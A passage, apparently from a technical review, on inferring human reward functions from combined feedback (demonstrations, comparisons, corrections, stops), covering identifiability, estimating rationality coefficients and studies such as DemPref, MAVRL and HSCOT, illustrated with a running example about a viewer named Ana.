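Skalse and colleagues prove that the average reward with the curtains could be any number. For example, watching is worth 10 on average with the curtains if its reward is −17 when she wakes up tired and 13 when she wakes up fine. The average without the curtains is still −2. The proof requires rewards that depend on what happens after an action. If rewards are assumed to depend only on the situation and the action, they can no longer be redistributed across outcomes in this way, but they can still be shaped.

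### Several environments

Observing Ana on a different kind of evening may be more useful than adding a different kind of feedback. On Fridays she can sleep in, so a late episode doesn't lead to a tired morning. If she enjoys television and hates being tired, watching is worth 4 on a Friday and she should watch. If she mildly dislikes television and doesn't mind being tired, watching is worth −1.4 and she should go to bed. We can therefore tell these two accounts apart from her Friday choices, though not from another hundred Wednesdays, as long as an episode is worth the same to her on both days.

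The theorem that Cao and colleagues proved about two discount factors also covers two environments. For a noisily rational person with a known β, they show that the rewards must have the form

R(s, a) = ln π(a|s) / β + V(s) − γ × (average V of the next situations)

where π(a|s) is the observed probability of action a in situation s, and V(s) is the value of being in s, which one policy leaves open. In a second environment, the probabilities and the values change but the rewards don't, so the two expressions for each reward must be equal. With ten situations and three actions, this gives 30 equations for 20 unknown values. If the actions' effects differ enough between the two environments, the result is the same as with two discount factors.

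*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies perfectly rational agents, whose choices contain no noise to reveal the scale of their rewards. It separates ambiguity about how to write a reward function down, such as its units, from ambiguity that further experiments could remove. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. It would take the same route if it also liked square y, but less than x. Moving the walls reveals that it likes y, and that it goes there instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

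If the experimenter can design any environment, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. Amin and Singh first have the agent choose between many pairs of situations at a time. Each round halves the candidates for the best and the worst. They then have the agent choose between each remaining situation and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjust the odds until the agent switches. If Ana switched when the gamble offered a 60 per cent chance of her best evening, the evening she could have for certain would be worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 16 situations and a precision of 0.01, the procedure takes about 15 experiments.

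Nobody can redesign Ana's life so freely. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only choose from a fixed list of environments. Their method picks the environment that would rule out the most reward functions if the agent behaved in the least informative way. They prove that this method rules out nearly as much as the best possible strategy, with only modestly more experiments. They also simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even for the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried.

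All of this requires preferences that stay the same from one environment to the next. If Ana's rewards can change at every step, the reward for each situation is a separate unknown at each step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) adds assumptions instead of sources. One of its methods picks a reward function that changes as few times as the behaviour allows, and another looks for one built from as few features as possible. In Ana's case, assuming either few changes or few features would be a normative assumption.

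### Choosing environments and feedback together

Larian and colleagues combine the choice of environment with the choice of feedback. They prove that unlimited feedback in one environment is not enough if another allows trade-offs that the first cannot produce. For example, if Ana could only ever trade one hour of viewing for one hour of rest each evening, her choices would show which she values more but not by how much. They then sampled 200 layouts of a six-square grid and found that complete sets of optimal demonstrations left a thin wedge of possible reward functions in some layouts and a wide one in others.

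Their method, HSCOT, first lists every constraint that any available feedback could impose. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new constraints until the chosen environments cover the whole list, then picks pieces of feedback from those environments in the same way. They tested it in a 6-by-6 grid world and in a world with lava, where the true reward penalised distance from the goal, touching lava, being next to lava and taking steps. They held out 10 of each world's 50 layouts for testing and repeated everything with 10 random seeds. The baseline drew the same amount of feedback at random.

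In the grid world, HSCOT had no regret on the held-out layouts with any of the four types of feedback, while random selection did substantially worse. In the lava world, HSCOT's regret was close to zero. HSCOT also used fewer environments on average than random selection (4.3 against 5.2 for demonstrations in the grid world, and 12.0 against 15.0 for stops in the lava world), although the difference was negligible for corrections in the lava world (6.9 against 7.0). HSCOT covered every constraint on the list and random selection covered only a small fraction, but this comparison is not very informative, because HSCOT keeps going until it has covered them all.

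The experiment is better evidence for choosing environments carefully than for mixing types of feedback. Combining demonstrations with another type also brought regret close to zero, but in the grid world each type reached zero alone, so adding a second could not lower it further. How useful a type was also depended on where the feedback was given. With random selection in the lava world, stops did better than comparisons because they came just before the robot touched lava, whereas two randomly chosen routes rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

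HSCOT also has an advantage that an observer of Ana would lack, because it models a teacher who already knows the true reward function and chooses feedback to convey it to a machine. The feedback contains no errors, and no people took part.

### If the assumed planner is wrong

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely perfectly rational, or noisily rational in exactly the way a model assumes. A wrong assumption about how a person chooses actions can narrow the possible reward functions to a set that excludes the true one.

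Suppose that an hour of rest is worth 2.5 hours of viewing to Ana, but she gives rest only two-thirds of its proper weight when she demonstrates an evening. She then acts as if it were worth about 1.67 hours and demonstrates one episode. Her comparisons are unbiased, and she still prefers no episodes to two. The observer has the same data as before, assumes that she makes no errors, and concludes that an hour of rest is worth between 1 and 2 hours of viewing. Throughout that range one episode is at least as good as none, but at the true value she would be better off watching nothing.

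More demonstrations would narrow the range around 1.67. More comparisons would eventually contradict them, but only because they don't share the bias.

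## How much weight should each source get?

One approval outweighed one night of watching in the earlier sum because the observer had given Ana's approvals a β of 2 and her actions a β of 1. Nobody had measured either number. When the two candidate reward functions are mirror images, as they were there, each choice changes the log odds by

β × (difference in reward between the two options)

so β acts as the weight of a source. With a β of 1 for both sources, the night and the approval would have cancelled out. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, observe that earlier work often left β at 1 or used the same value for every type of feedback. They argue for estimating it from data instead.

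### Only the ratios show up in the data

The difficulty is that the choice formula contains the reward only as a product with β. Multiply every reward by a positive number c, divide every β by c, and the product stays the same:

(β / c) × (c × r) = β × r

The joint likelihood multiplies together one such formula for each piece of evidence, so it doesn't change either:

P(data | c × r, β₁/c, …, βₙ/c) = P(data | r, β₁, …, βₙ)

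Suppose Ana plays a comedy rather than a thriller 73 per cent of the time, and picks the comedy 88 per cent of the time when someone asks her to compare the two. The log odds are 1 for her actions and 2 for her comparisons. The comedy might be better by 1, with a β of 1 for her actions and 2 for her comparisons, or better by 10, with βs of 0.1 and 0.2. Either way, her comparisons have twice the β of her actions.

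Not knowing c does little harm, because the best evening for Ana is the same whatever c is. The observer can choose a unit, for example by setting one source's β to 1. But the ratio of 2 depends on the assumption that both sources reflect the same reward function. If Ana picks the comedy more often in comparisons because she wants to seem cheerful, the observer will wrongly conclude that her comparisons are more reliable than they are.

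### Surveys and real journeys

Economists and transport researchers faced this problem when they combined records of what people chose with surveys of what people said they would choose. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa did this for commuters in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990). Bhat and Castelar place that paper and Swait and Louviere's 1993 work in a long history of combining the two kinds of data.

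Surveys can fill gaps in the record of real choices. Longer journeys tend to cost more, so it is hard to tell from real journeys how much travellers mind the time and how much they mind the fare. A survey can vary time and fare separately. It can also cover products that few people have had a chance to buy. *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles* (Brownstone, Bunch and Train, 1999), for example, used Californian households' stated preferences among petrol, electric, methanol and natural gas vehicles.

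Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, give each travel option two scores:

score in real journeys = shared trade-offs + terms for real journeys only

score in the survey = μ × (shared trade-offs + terms for the survey only)

Here μ (mu) is the β of the survey answers divided by the β of the real choices. The researchers set the β of the real choices to 1, so a μ below 1 means the survey answers are noisier than the real choices. Survey data alone can't separate μ from the trade-offs, but the two sources together can, because the same trade-offs appear in both.

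They applied this to a rail operator's plan to put better carriages on more of its trains, using 255 real choices between train, bus and car and 434 survey answers from bus and car passengers. The estimate of μ was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so the two sources seemed about equally noisy.

The real choices and the survey still gave different estimates of what travellers wanted. For business travellers, an hour on the train or bus was worth about 1,500 yen according to the real choices, 400 according to the survey and 560 according to the joint model. These estimates are rough, but the published log-likelihoods can be used to test whether the trade-offs were the same in both sources. Two separate models fit better than the joint one by 7.2 units of log-likelihood, with three more parameters. If the trade-offs were the same, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about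 one in 400 studies. This figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the test treats several answers from one passenger as independent. A scale parameter can correct for one source being noisier, but not for a difference in the trade-offs themselves.

Morikawa and colleagues did allow for some bias. They gave rail a different baseline appeal in each source, 1.40 in real journeys and 0.91 in the survey, and used only the real-journey figure for forecasting. That makes sense for a rail operator, which needs to know what passengers will do. Ana's assistant can't follow the same rule, because her actions may be the biased source.

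### Calibration with a known reward

An observer can also measure β by giving someone a task whose reward function is already known. Say that Ana plays a game in which one route earns a point more than another, and she takes the better route 15 times out of 20. The odds are 3 to 1, so her β is ln 3, or about 1.1. With more complicated choices, the observer looks for the β that makes the choices most probable:

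β̂ = the β that maximises Σ log P(choice | known reward, β)

The observer then uses β̂ to interpret her choices when the reward is unknown.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this in a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares with a goal in one corner. Each reward function gave a value to each of four colours. They scaled all the reward functions to the same overall size so that β had a definite value. For each type of feedback, a simulated person responded 20 times under four known reward functions, then 5 times under an unknown one. They compared a learner that used the fitted β with one that used a β of 1 and one that used the true β. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true rewards and 1 is no better than acting at random.

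When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted learner did much better than the default and about as well as the learner that knew the true β, whether it learned from demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops. When the person was more reliable than the default assumed, using the default did little harm.

To see why overestimating β is worse, suppose that Ana prefers bed to watching by 1 and has a true β of 1. In five independent choices, she will slip at least three times about once in eight attempts. If she slips exactly three times, the evidence favours the wrong reward function, but how strongly depends on the β that the observer assumes:

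| Assumed β | Odds in favour of the wrong reward function |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 (correct) | 2.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 |

An observer who assumes 0.2 learns slowly but can still revise their conclusions when Ana makes a few better choices, whereas one who assumes 5 is already almost certain. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing too low rather than too high when a good estimate isn't available.

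They also offer a proof that a low β̂ is harmless if the person never makes mistakes, on the grounds that the true reward function is still among the best fits. The proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, and the claim isn't true in general. Suppose Ana always goes to bed and the true difference in reward is 1. An observer who assumes a β of 1 will find a difference of 2 more probable, because it makes her consistent choices more likely. The observer still knows which option she prefers, but overestimates how strongly she prefers it. This fits the simulations, where underestimating β hardly affected regret but left the inferred rewards further from the true ones.

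When an observer combines sources, lowering the β of Ana's comparisons gives more relative weight to her actions, including the errors in them. A cautious observer who has no reason to doubt one source in particular should lower every β by the same proportion.

### Fitting β to biased people

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with three systematic biases. Short-sighted people gave too little weight to later rewards, people with an "extremal" bias attended mostly to the most intense moments, and optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes (pessimists underestimated it). The learner assumed all of them were merely noisy.

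For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases, though often not as far as a learner that knew the exact bias. When both biases were moderate, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for the learner that knew the biases. Fitting β made no difference for optimism. Fitting β also helped with short-sighted comparisons, but hardly at all with short-sighted emergency stops.

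Part of the explanation is how well β carries over between tasks. For short-sighted people, the best-fitting β was nearly the same whatever the reward function, so a value from one task suited the next. For optimists it varied more. But a stable β wasn't enough when people were extremely short-sighted, because all the candidate reward functions fitted their behaviour about equally well and the learner could not pick out the true one.

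### Seven people and a sliding dot

The researchers then tried calibration on seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. They made the demonstrations hard on purpose. A dot moved six squares a second and kept sliding in the same direction if the participant didn't press a key in time. Participants had unlimited time for the comparisons and could see how long each route spent on each colour.

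The researchers fitted β to a participant's feedback on four reward functions and used it to infer the fifth, repeating this for each of the five. The fitted β worked better than a default β of 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the improvement was larger when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). The difference was not significant for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly.

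The study shows that β can differ greatly between two sources from the same person, and that 20 answers can be enough to make use of the difference. The study is weaker evidence about preferences. The 35 tests came from only seven people, and the reward function was on the screen throughout, so β measured how well participants could steer a dot towards colours that someone else had chosen. The test also used the same game as the calibration.

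Calibration assumes that a person's reliability carries over from the known task to the real one. Ana could be good at steering a dot but still bad at switching off an episode. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires getting a person to adopt a given reward function, which may be difficult outside the laboratory, although they cite a driving simulator where similar calibration worked well. They also suggest estimating β together with an unknown reward function, but then the data again determine only the ratios between sources.

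An observer can check part of this assumption. If Ana's comparisons have twice the β of her demonstrations in the game, they should also have twice the β on her real evenings. A different ratio would mean that the reliability of at least one source had changed, or that the two sources no longer shared a reward function. The same ratio would be less conclusive, because both sources could have become half as reliable. The observer would then be overestimating both βs, which is more dangerous than underestimating them.

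### Which source to ask next

An observer who knows how reliable each source is can work out which question is likely to be most useful. Jeon and colleagues propose asking for the type of feedback with the highest expected information gain:

expected gain = average of log₂ [ P(answer | r) / P(answer) ]

The average covers every candidate reward function and every answer, weighted by how likely the observer thinks they are. P(answer) is the probability of the answer before the observer knows which candidate is right. If all the candidates predict the same answer, the gain is zero because the observer learns nothing from asking.

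In the example with two mirror-image reward functions at even odds, an approval with a β of 2 yields 0.47 bits, and a night of watching Ana with a β of 1 yields 0.16. If both are equal trouble, the observer should ask for approval. Jeon and colleagues note that the rule can account for burdens such as the person's time. If an approval is four times as much trouble as a night of watching, it yields only 0.12 bits per unit of trouble, and the observer should watch another night instead.

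Jeon and colleagues tested active selection on simulated people in eight 25-by-25 grids, four for learning and four for testing. The learner could make ten requests, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 true reward functions. Demonstrations were more useful at first, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine adjustments. Using both led to lower regret than using demonstrations alone, and it took fewer requests to reach that level than using comparisons alone. This supports the common practice of collecting demonstrations first and judgments second.

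However, the simulated people never made mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that when people are noisy, comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations, even if both sources have the same β. Someone giving a demonstration has many options, and a noisy person will often pick one that reveals little, whereas a comparison can leave out the options that reveal little.

A simplified version of their example shows the switch. Suppose Ana cares about only one of four things: an early night, a late night, bright lights or dim lights. The assistant doesn't know which. An evening with what she wants is worth 1, one with its opposite is worth −1, and any other is worth 0. She can demonstrate one of eight evenings, where four each offer one of these things and the other four offer none. Or the assistant can ask her to compare the early night with the late one.

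| β for both sources | Gain from a demonstration | Gain from the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 3 | 1.23 bits | 0.49 bits |

At a β of 1, Ana demonstrates one of the four uninformative evenings 44 per cent of the time. At a β of 3, this falls to 15 per cent, and a demonstration becomes much more useful because it can also show whether she cares about the lights. The comparison can't show which lights she wants, however reliable she is.

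The best order therefore depends on β, and a wrong β can lead a learner to ask the wrong questions. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. A learner that assumed 1 for all three did badly, mainly because it underestimated how reliable comparisons were and so missed good answers it could have asked for. In another simulation, the learner assumed a β of 10 when the true values were between 0.1 and 1, with demonstrations the most reliable. In that case, using the correct β to interpret the answers mattered more than using it to choose the questions.

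### Different reliability for different things

Ana may be careful about some aspects of an evening and careless about others. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each feature of a person's behaviour its own rationality coefficient:

P(behaviour) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁ + β₂w₂Φ₂ + …)

where Φ is the amount of each feature and w is its weight in the reward function. If someone carries a mug past a laptop at a different distance each time, w may be near zero because they don't care about the laptop, or β may be near zero because they were concentrating on the coffee. Demonstrations alone can't distinguish the two.

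Using a separate β for each feature makes the scaling problem worse. With one β per source, the observer didn't know the overall size of the rewards, but could still learn how Ana trades viewing against rest. Now the observer can double the weight on rest and halve the β for rest in every source without changing any prediction, so the trade-off is unknown too. Ana's two switch points had the same problem, since each gave only the product of k and a bias.

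This is why the robot asks for a second, guided set of demonstrations. It names a feature that varied more across the first set than it would have if the person had been attending to it. The robot then assigns a high β to the named feature in the new set and a low β to the others, and does the opposite for the first set. The researchers chose the high and low values using simulated people.

Twelve people tried this by guiding a real robot arm as it carried a mug. Learned rewards improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the neglected feature. They got worse by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the weights, because without them the demonstrations given after the robot named the feature also made the rewards worse, by 0.017. When all three kinds of request were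 given the same weights, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature still mattered, because it gave the learner a reason to assign those weights. But the robot always named the right feature, and participants knew from the start that all four features mattered, so the study didn't test whether the method can recognise when someone really is indifferent to a feature.

Reliability can also vary with circumstances. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* discusses the idea that some consumers simply choose more randomly than others, and reports that allowing for this improved models of consumer choice. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, apply the idea to people who compare answers written by AI systems. They assume one reward function for everyone and let reliability depend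 on a person's context x, such as age:

reliability(x) = known baseline(x) + learned adjustment(x)

Without the baseline, the scaling problem would prevent any amount of data from separating the reliability from the rewards. For a single person, x could be the time of day. An observer might set Ana's reliability at breakfast to 1 and estimate how far it falls by eleven at night. This would require assuming that she wants the same things at both times.

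### Where a single number fails

Ana's mistakes may all go the same way, whereas a low β describes someone who makes mistakes in all directions. Suppose she watches on 70 per cent of nights and approves of going to bed 88 per cent of the time. The log odds in favour of bed are −0.85 in her actions and 2 in her approvals. No pair of positive βs can fit both, because changing β affects how strong a preference looks but not its direction.

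If the observer fits the βs anyway and doesn't allow negative values, one of them will be zero. Either Ana prefers sleep and her actions are random, or she prefers watching and her approvals are random. As with fixed weights, which explanation fits better depends on how often the observer asks for approval.

Liu and colleagues allow negative reliability, for people who tend to prefer the worse answer. A negative β for Ana's actions would fit both of her records exactly, but it would imply that late at night she tends to choose the film she likes less. If she chooses the same films at eleven at night as in comparisons at noon, a negative β is the wrong explanation. She is biased towards whatever is already playing, and a model needs a separate term for that bias, like the separate baselines for rail.

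A strong bias can make a source look reliable. If Ana watches the next episode every night, her record is perfectly consistent, and an observer who treats consistency as reliability will give it a very high weight. A calibration game would expose the mistake only if it tempted her the way the next episode does.

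## Do systems that combine sources learn preferences better?

Systems that combine sources usually learn preferences better, if "better" means getting closer to a reward function that the experimenters already know. Nearly every experiment starts from such a function, which may be the score in a video game, a formula in a simulator or a task that researchers have asked people to teach. This makes success easy to measure, but it also removes the hardest part of the problem, because nobody has a formula for what a real person wants.

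### Demonstrations and comparisons

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained programs to play nine Atari games without seeing the score. Each program began by copying recordings of an expert player. It then played on its own while an annotator compared pairs of clips, each under two seconds long, and picked the one that came closer to the game's goal. A neural network fitted a reward function to these answers using the choice formula, and the program practised earning that reward. The annotator then judged clips of the new play, and the cycle repeated.

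In most runs the annotator was another program that preferred whichever clip earned more points, so all of its comparisons came from a single reward function. With the recordings and about 1,000 comparisons, the game-playing programs beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Programs trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Players have to explore a lot before they score in these games, so a program that moves more or less at random produces few clips worth comparing. But recordings of poor play could do harm. In Enduro, where the expert was not very good, programs did better without the recordings.

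Ibarz and colleagues also ran the experiment with paid contractors as annotators. The results were similar to those with the program annotator in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors might have made mistakes, or they might have wanted something other than points. Both seem to have mattered in Montezuma's Revenge, where they penalised the character's death although dying costs no points, and where a few wrong labels can do a lot of damage. They also favoured clips in which the character seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which looks like a bias because their instructions were to judge only what happened in the clip. The programs then got stuck repeating fruitless moves.

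This analysis came close to separating preference from error in real people, but it relied on comparing the contractors' answers with the score. It did not use the gap between demonstrations and comparisons, which would have been hard to interpret because a game tester gave the demonstrations and contractors made the comparisons.

In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) wanted to save people time when teaching robots. Their method, DemPref, learns from demonstrations first and comparisons second, as is usual, and chooses each comparison to be as informative as possible. They first tested it on simulated people whose feedback followed one known set of weights. One demonstration and 10 comparisons gave an estimate as accurate as 30 comparisons alone in a driving simulator, 35 in a moon-landing game and 20 with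 a simulated robot arm. With the arm, which is hard to steer well, three demonstrations did worse than one because the extra demonstrations made the method more confident in a worse starting estimate. The comparisons then took longer to correct it.

Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach for a target while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one that learned from a single demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the robot trained on both sources did the task better and preferred that system for future use (p = 0.02 in both cases). Robots trained on demonstrations alone often didn't reach for the target, because they had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block. The study didn't include a system that learned only from comparisons, so it doesn't show whether people needed to give the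 demonstration.

The order of the two steps reflects Palan and colleagues' view that comparisons are more accurate than demonstrations, partly because robots are awkward to steer and partly because people may not want a machine to act as they do. They cite research that supports the second reason in the case of aggressive driving. Bıyık and colleagues kept the same order in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020). In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), Bıyık also looks for sources more reliable than demonstrations and develops several kinds of comparison, including rankings.

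This is a normative assumption, but it is easy to accept when the errors are keyboard slips. For Ana, it would mean trusting her choice between two sketches of an evening over how she actually spends the evening.

### Adding corrections

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, let people teach a robot arm by guiding it through a whole task, pushing it to correct part of a movement, or ranking movements it had made. The robot generates slightly altered versions of each demonstration and correction, and assumes that the person's own version is better. A neural network then learns a reward function by minimising

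total loss = demonstration loss + correction loss + ranking loss

Each loss is high when the reward function ranks movements differently from the person. A designer can give one source more weight by generating more altered versions for that source. Mehta and Losey weighted all three sources equally.

The first experiment used 15 simulated people, who taught a robot arm to carry coffee either close to a table or around a laptop. Each simulated person gave six pieces of feedback based on one known reward function. Two pieces of each of the three kinds led to lower regret than six of one kind or three each of two kinds (p < 0.05). Because the total was fixed, this is a fairly good test of whether variety helps. However, corrections had a timing advantage, because the robot updated its estimate after each correction but received all the demonstrations before its first update.

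Fifteen real people then taught a robot arm, five for each of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping away from the person, and scooping and pouring. Each person tried four learning methods and gave six pieces of feedback for each. The method that used all three sources had lower regret than two of the other methods on every task, and than the third on one task. Participants also rated it the best learner.

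However, the rival methods used different algorithms as well as different feedback. One of them, the Atari method of Ibarz and colleagues, had learned from thousands of comparisons in its original setting but received only four here. No participant taught the same algorithm first with one source and then with three, so the study can't show how much the variety of feedback contributed. The study also measured regret against the assigned task, so it shows how well a robot learned the instructions given to the participant, which is easier than learning what the participant wanted.

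### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. A description gives one score to a group of similar moments, such as those in which a walking robot leans forward. The researchers produced about 10,000 examples of each kind in each of ten simulated worlds, which included walking robots and motorway driving. All the feedback came from each world's true reward function, either directly or through programs trained to maximise it.

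Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat comparisons, the most widely used kind. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally worked best, and descriptions still worked well with added noise. These results may overstate their performance, because the computer could calculate the average reward of each group, whereas a person would have to judge it.

Metz and colleagues combined the sources by training a separate reward function on each and averaging the predictions. In a second version, they gave less weight to more uncertain predictions. The combination matched the best single source on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, but did no better than the average single source on Walker2d, a simulated walker. Preliminary tests suggested that a few well-chosen sources worked better together than all six.

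Averaging can also give a result that depends on the units. Suppose Ana, rating out of ten, scores bed 3 points higher than watching, while a model of her choices assigns watching a reward 0.85 higher than bed. The average is higher for bed. If she had given the same ratings out of one, the gap between them would be only 0.3, and the average would be higher for watching. Rescaling the two reward functions stops the units from changing the result, but someone still has to decide how many rating points equal a given difference in the reward inferred from her choices.

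### Inferring one hidden reward function

In MAVRL, Baur and colleagues treat every piece of feedback as an observation of one hidden reward function and multiply the probabilities, as in the reward-rational choice model. They designed it this way to avoid both averaging and hand-chosen weights for the losses. MAVRL outputs a range of plausible rewards, which shows where the feedback leaves the reward uncertain.

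When only one number is unknown, a computer can apply Bayes' rule by trying every value. Let d be how much better bed is for Ana than watching, and suppose the observer starts with a bell curve for d with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ana then watches on one night and approves of bed once. If β is 1 for actions and 2 for approvals, the mean rises to about 0.26 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.72. But a robot's reward function may have a different value for every action in every situation, which gives far too many combinations to try.

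MAVRL therefore settles for an approximation, with a separate bell curve for the reward of each action in each situation. A neural network called the encoder supplies the curves. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a few pieces of each kind of feedback.
2. Run the encoder on the situations and actions in them, to get a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each reward.
3. Draw a possible reward from each curve, r = μ + σε, where ε is a random number from a standard bell curve.
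4. Use a second network to estimate the action values Q, which the formulas for demonstrations and stops need.
5. Use each source's own formula to calculate how probable its feedback would be, given these rewards and action values.
6. Adjust both networks to increase the score below.

score = Σ log P(feedback | r, Q), summed over the sources − λ₁ × distance from the starting curves − λ₂ × mismatch between r and Q

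Writing the draw as μ + σε makes it possible to calculate how a small change in μ or σ would change the score. The first penalty keeps each curve near its starting point unless the feedback justifies moving it. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so the second penalty pushes Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) towards r(s, a), where s′ and a′ are the next situation and action.

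In MAVRL, every source contributes a log probability, so all sources use the same unit. This is an advantage over hand-balanced losses, where a designer has to decide whether one demonstration should count for more than 25 comparisons. MAVRL calculates how much each piece of feedback counts from how strongly it favours one reward function over another. Adding a new source requires only a formula for its probability.

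The calculation still depends on an assumed reliability for each source. For demonstrations and comparisons this is β, which acts as a weight, so by choosing it the designer still decides how much those sources count. Baur and colleagues note that MAVRL could estimate these reliabilities too, given plausible starting ranges. Someone also has to set λ₁ and λ₂. In one of their tests, an automatic search chose these and other settings by checking which did best under the true reward function, which nobody has for Ana.

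### What the extra sources added

Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL in three small grid worlds and three standard control problems, using comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. They simulated all the feedback for each environment from a single true reward function. They trained a policy on the inferred rewards and scored it under the true ones. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches a policy trained on the true rewards.

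In the main test, adding a source also added feedback. A grid-world learner with only ratings had 64 of them, while one with all four sources had 385 pieces of feedback. A second test fixed the total at 64 pieces, or 256 for LunarLander, and let the automatic search divide them between the sources:

| World | Main test: best single source | Main test: all four | Fixed total: best single source | Fixed total: all four |
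|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 115.7 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 112.4 |

Combining all four sources worked better than using any single one in the grid worlds of the main test, but most of that advantage disappeared when the total was fixed. Some of these scores are uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the small differences mean little, but the drop in the trap world is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

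Combining the right two sources could still help a lot. With the fixed total in the cliff world, demonstrations alone scored 45.4 and ratings alone 61.6, but a mixture of the two scored 99.1. In the world with sparse rewards, the mixture scored 88.2, compared with 60.7 for demonstrations alone and 64.7 for ratings alone. Demonstrations show in detail what to do along one route but little about the rest of the grid, while ratings are good at identifying the goal. A person with time for only 64 answers would do better to give these two kinds than a mix of every kind.

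How the sources are combined also matters. Averaging reward functions trained separately on each source scored 54.9 in the cliff world and 47.3 in the trap world, compared with 100 and 95.3 for MAVRL in the main test. Sampling methods can also infer one reward function from all the feedback, but they took about 155 seconds in the grid worlds, while MAVRL took under 5.

A high score doesn't show that a system has found the right reward function. Baur and colleagues also measured EPIC distance, which is zero when two reward functions differ only in ways that don't change which behaviour is best, such as scale and potential shaping. In the cliff world, the reward function learned from the combined sources led to perfect behaviour, but its distance from the true one was 0.48. In a test by Metz and colleagues, a simulated humanoid robot moved almost as well as an expert, although its learned rewards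 had little correlation with the true ones. An assistant could likewise handle all of Ana's weeknights correctly for the wrong reasons, then make mistakes when she bought blackout curtains.

Learning from all four sources made MAVRL's rewards more useful when conditions changed. The researchers made movement in the cliff and trap worlds less predictable, then retrained the policies without updating the rewards. Policies based on all four sources lost less than those based on a single source, and less than policies that simply copied the demonstrations.

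### Noise, bias and the single reward function

Baur and colleagues also tested MAVRL with a source's reliability set too high. They generated almost random comparisons, using a β of 0.01, but had MAVRL assume a β of 5. In the cliff world, the score from comparisons alone fell from 59.2 to 46.9, while the score from all four sources fell only from 100 to 90.3. Mistaken assumptions about ratings or stops did no harm there when the other sources were available.

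Demonstrations were the exception. When the researchers generated them with a β of 0.1 but MAVRL assumed a β of 10, the combined score fell to 38.1, even though only one of the 385 pieces of feedback was a demonstration. A demonstration contains many separate choices, and MAVRL treated each one as nearly perfect.

These tests covered noise, which reliable sources can often outweigh. MAVRL's estimate of its own uncertainty wouldn't reveal a bias. Suppose Ana watches on 70 of 100 nights and approves of bed all ten times that the observer asks. With the starting curve and βs used earlier, the estimate of d is about −0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.17. After 1,000 nights in the same proportions, it is about −0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the observer has only become surer that she slightly prefers watching.

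Combining sources improved accuracy in the simulations by Metz and colleagues and by Baur and colleagues. These simulations cannot show that combining sources separates preference from bias, because each simulated person had one reward function and made only random errors. Baur and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback may be systematically biased and leave this to future work.

None of the game and robot studies tested the separation with real people either. Such a test would need matching demonstrations and judgments from one person, a bias in at least one of them, and an independent way to check what the person wanted. In the robot studies, people gave both kinds of feedback, but the studies used the judgments to improve the robot's behaviour and did not examine what the differences revealed about the person.

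### Assistants that learn from conversation

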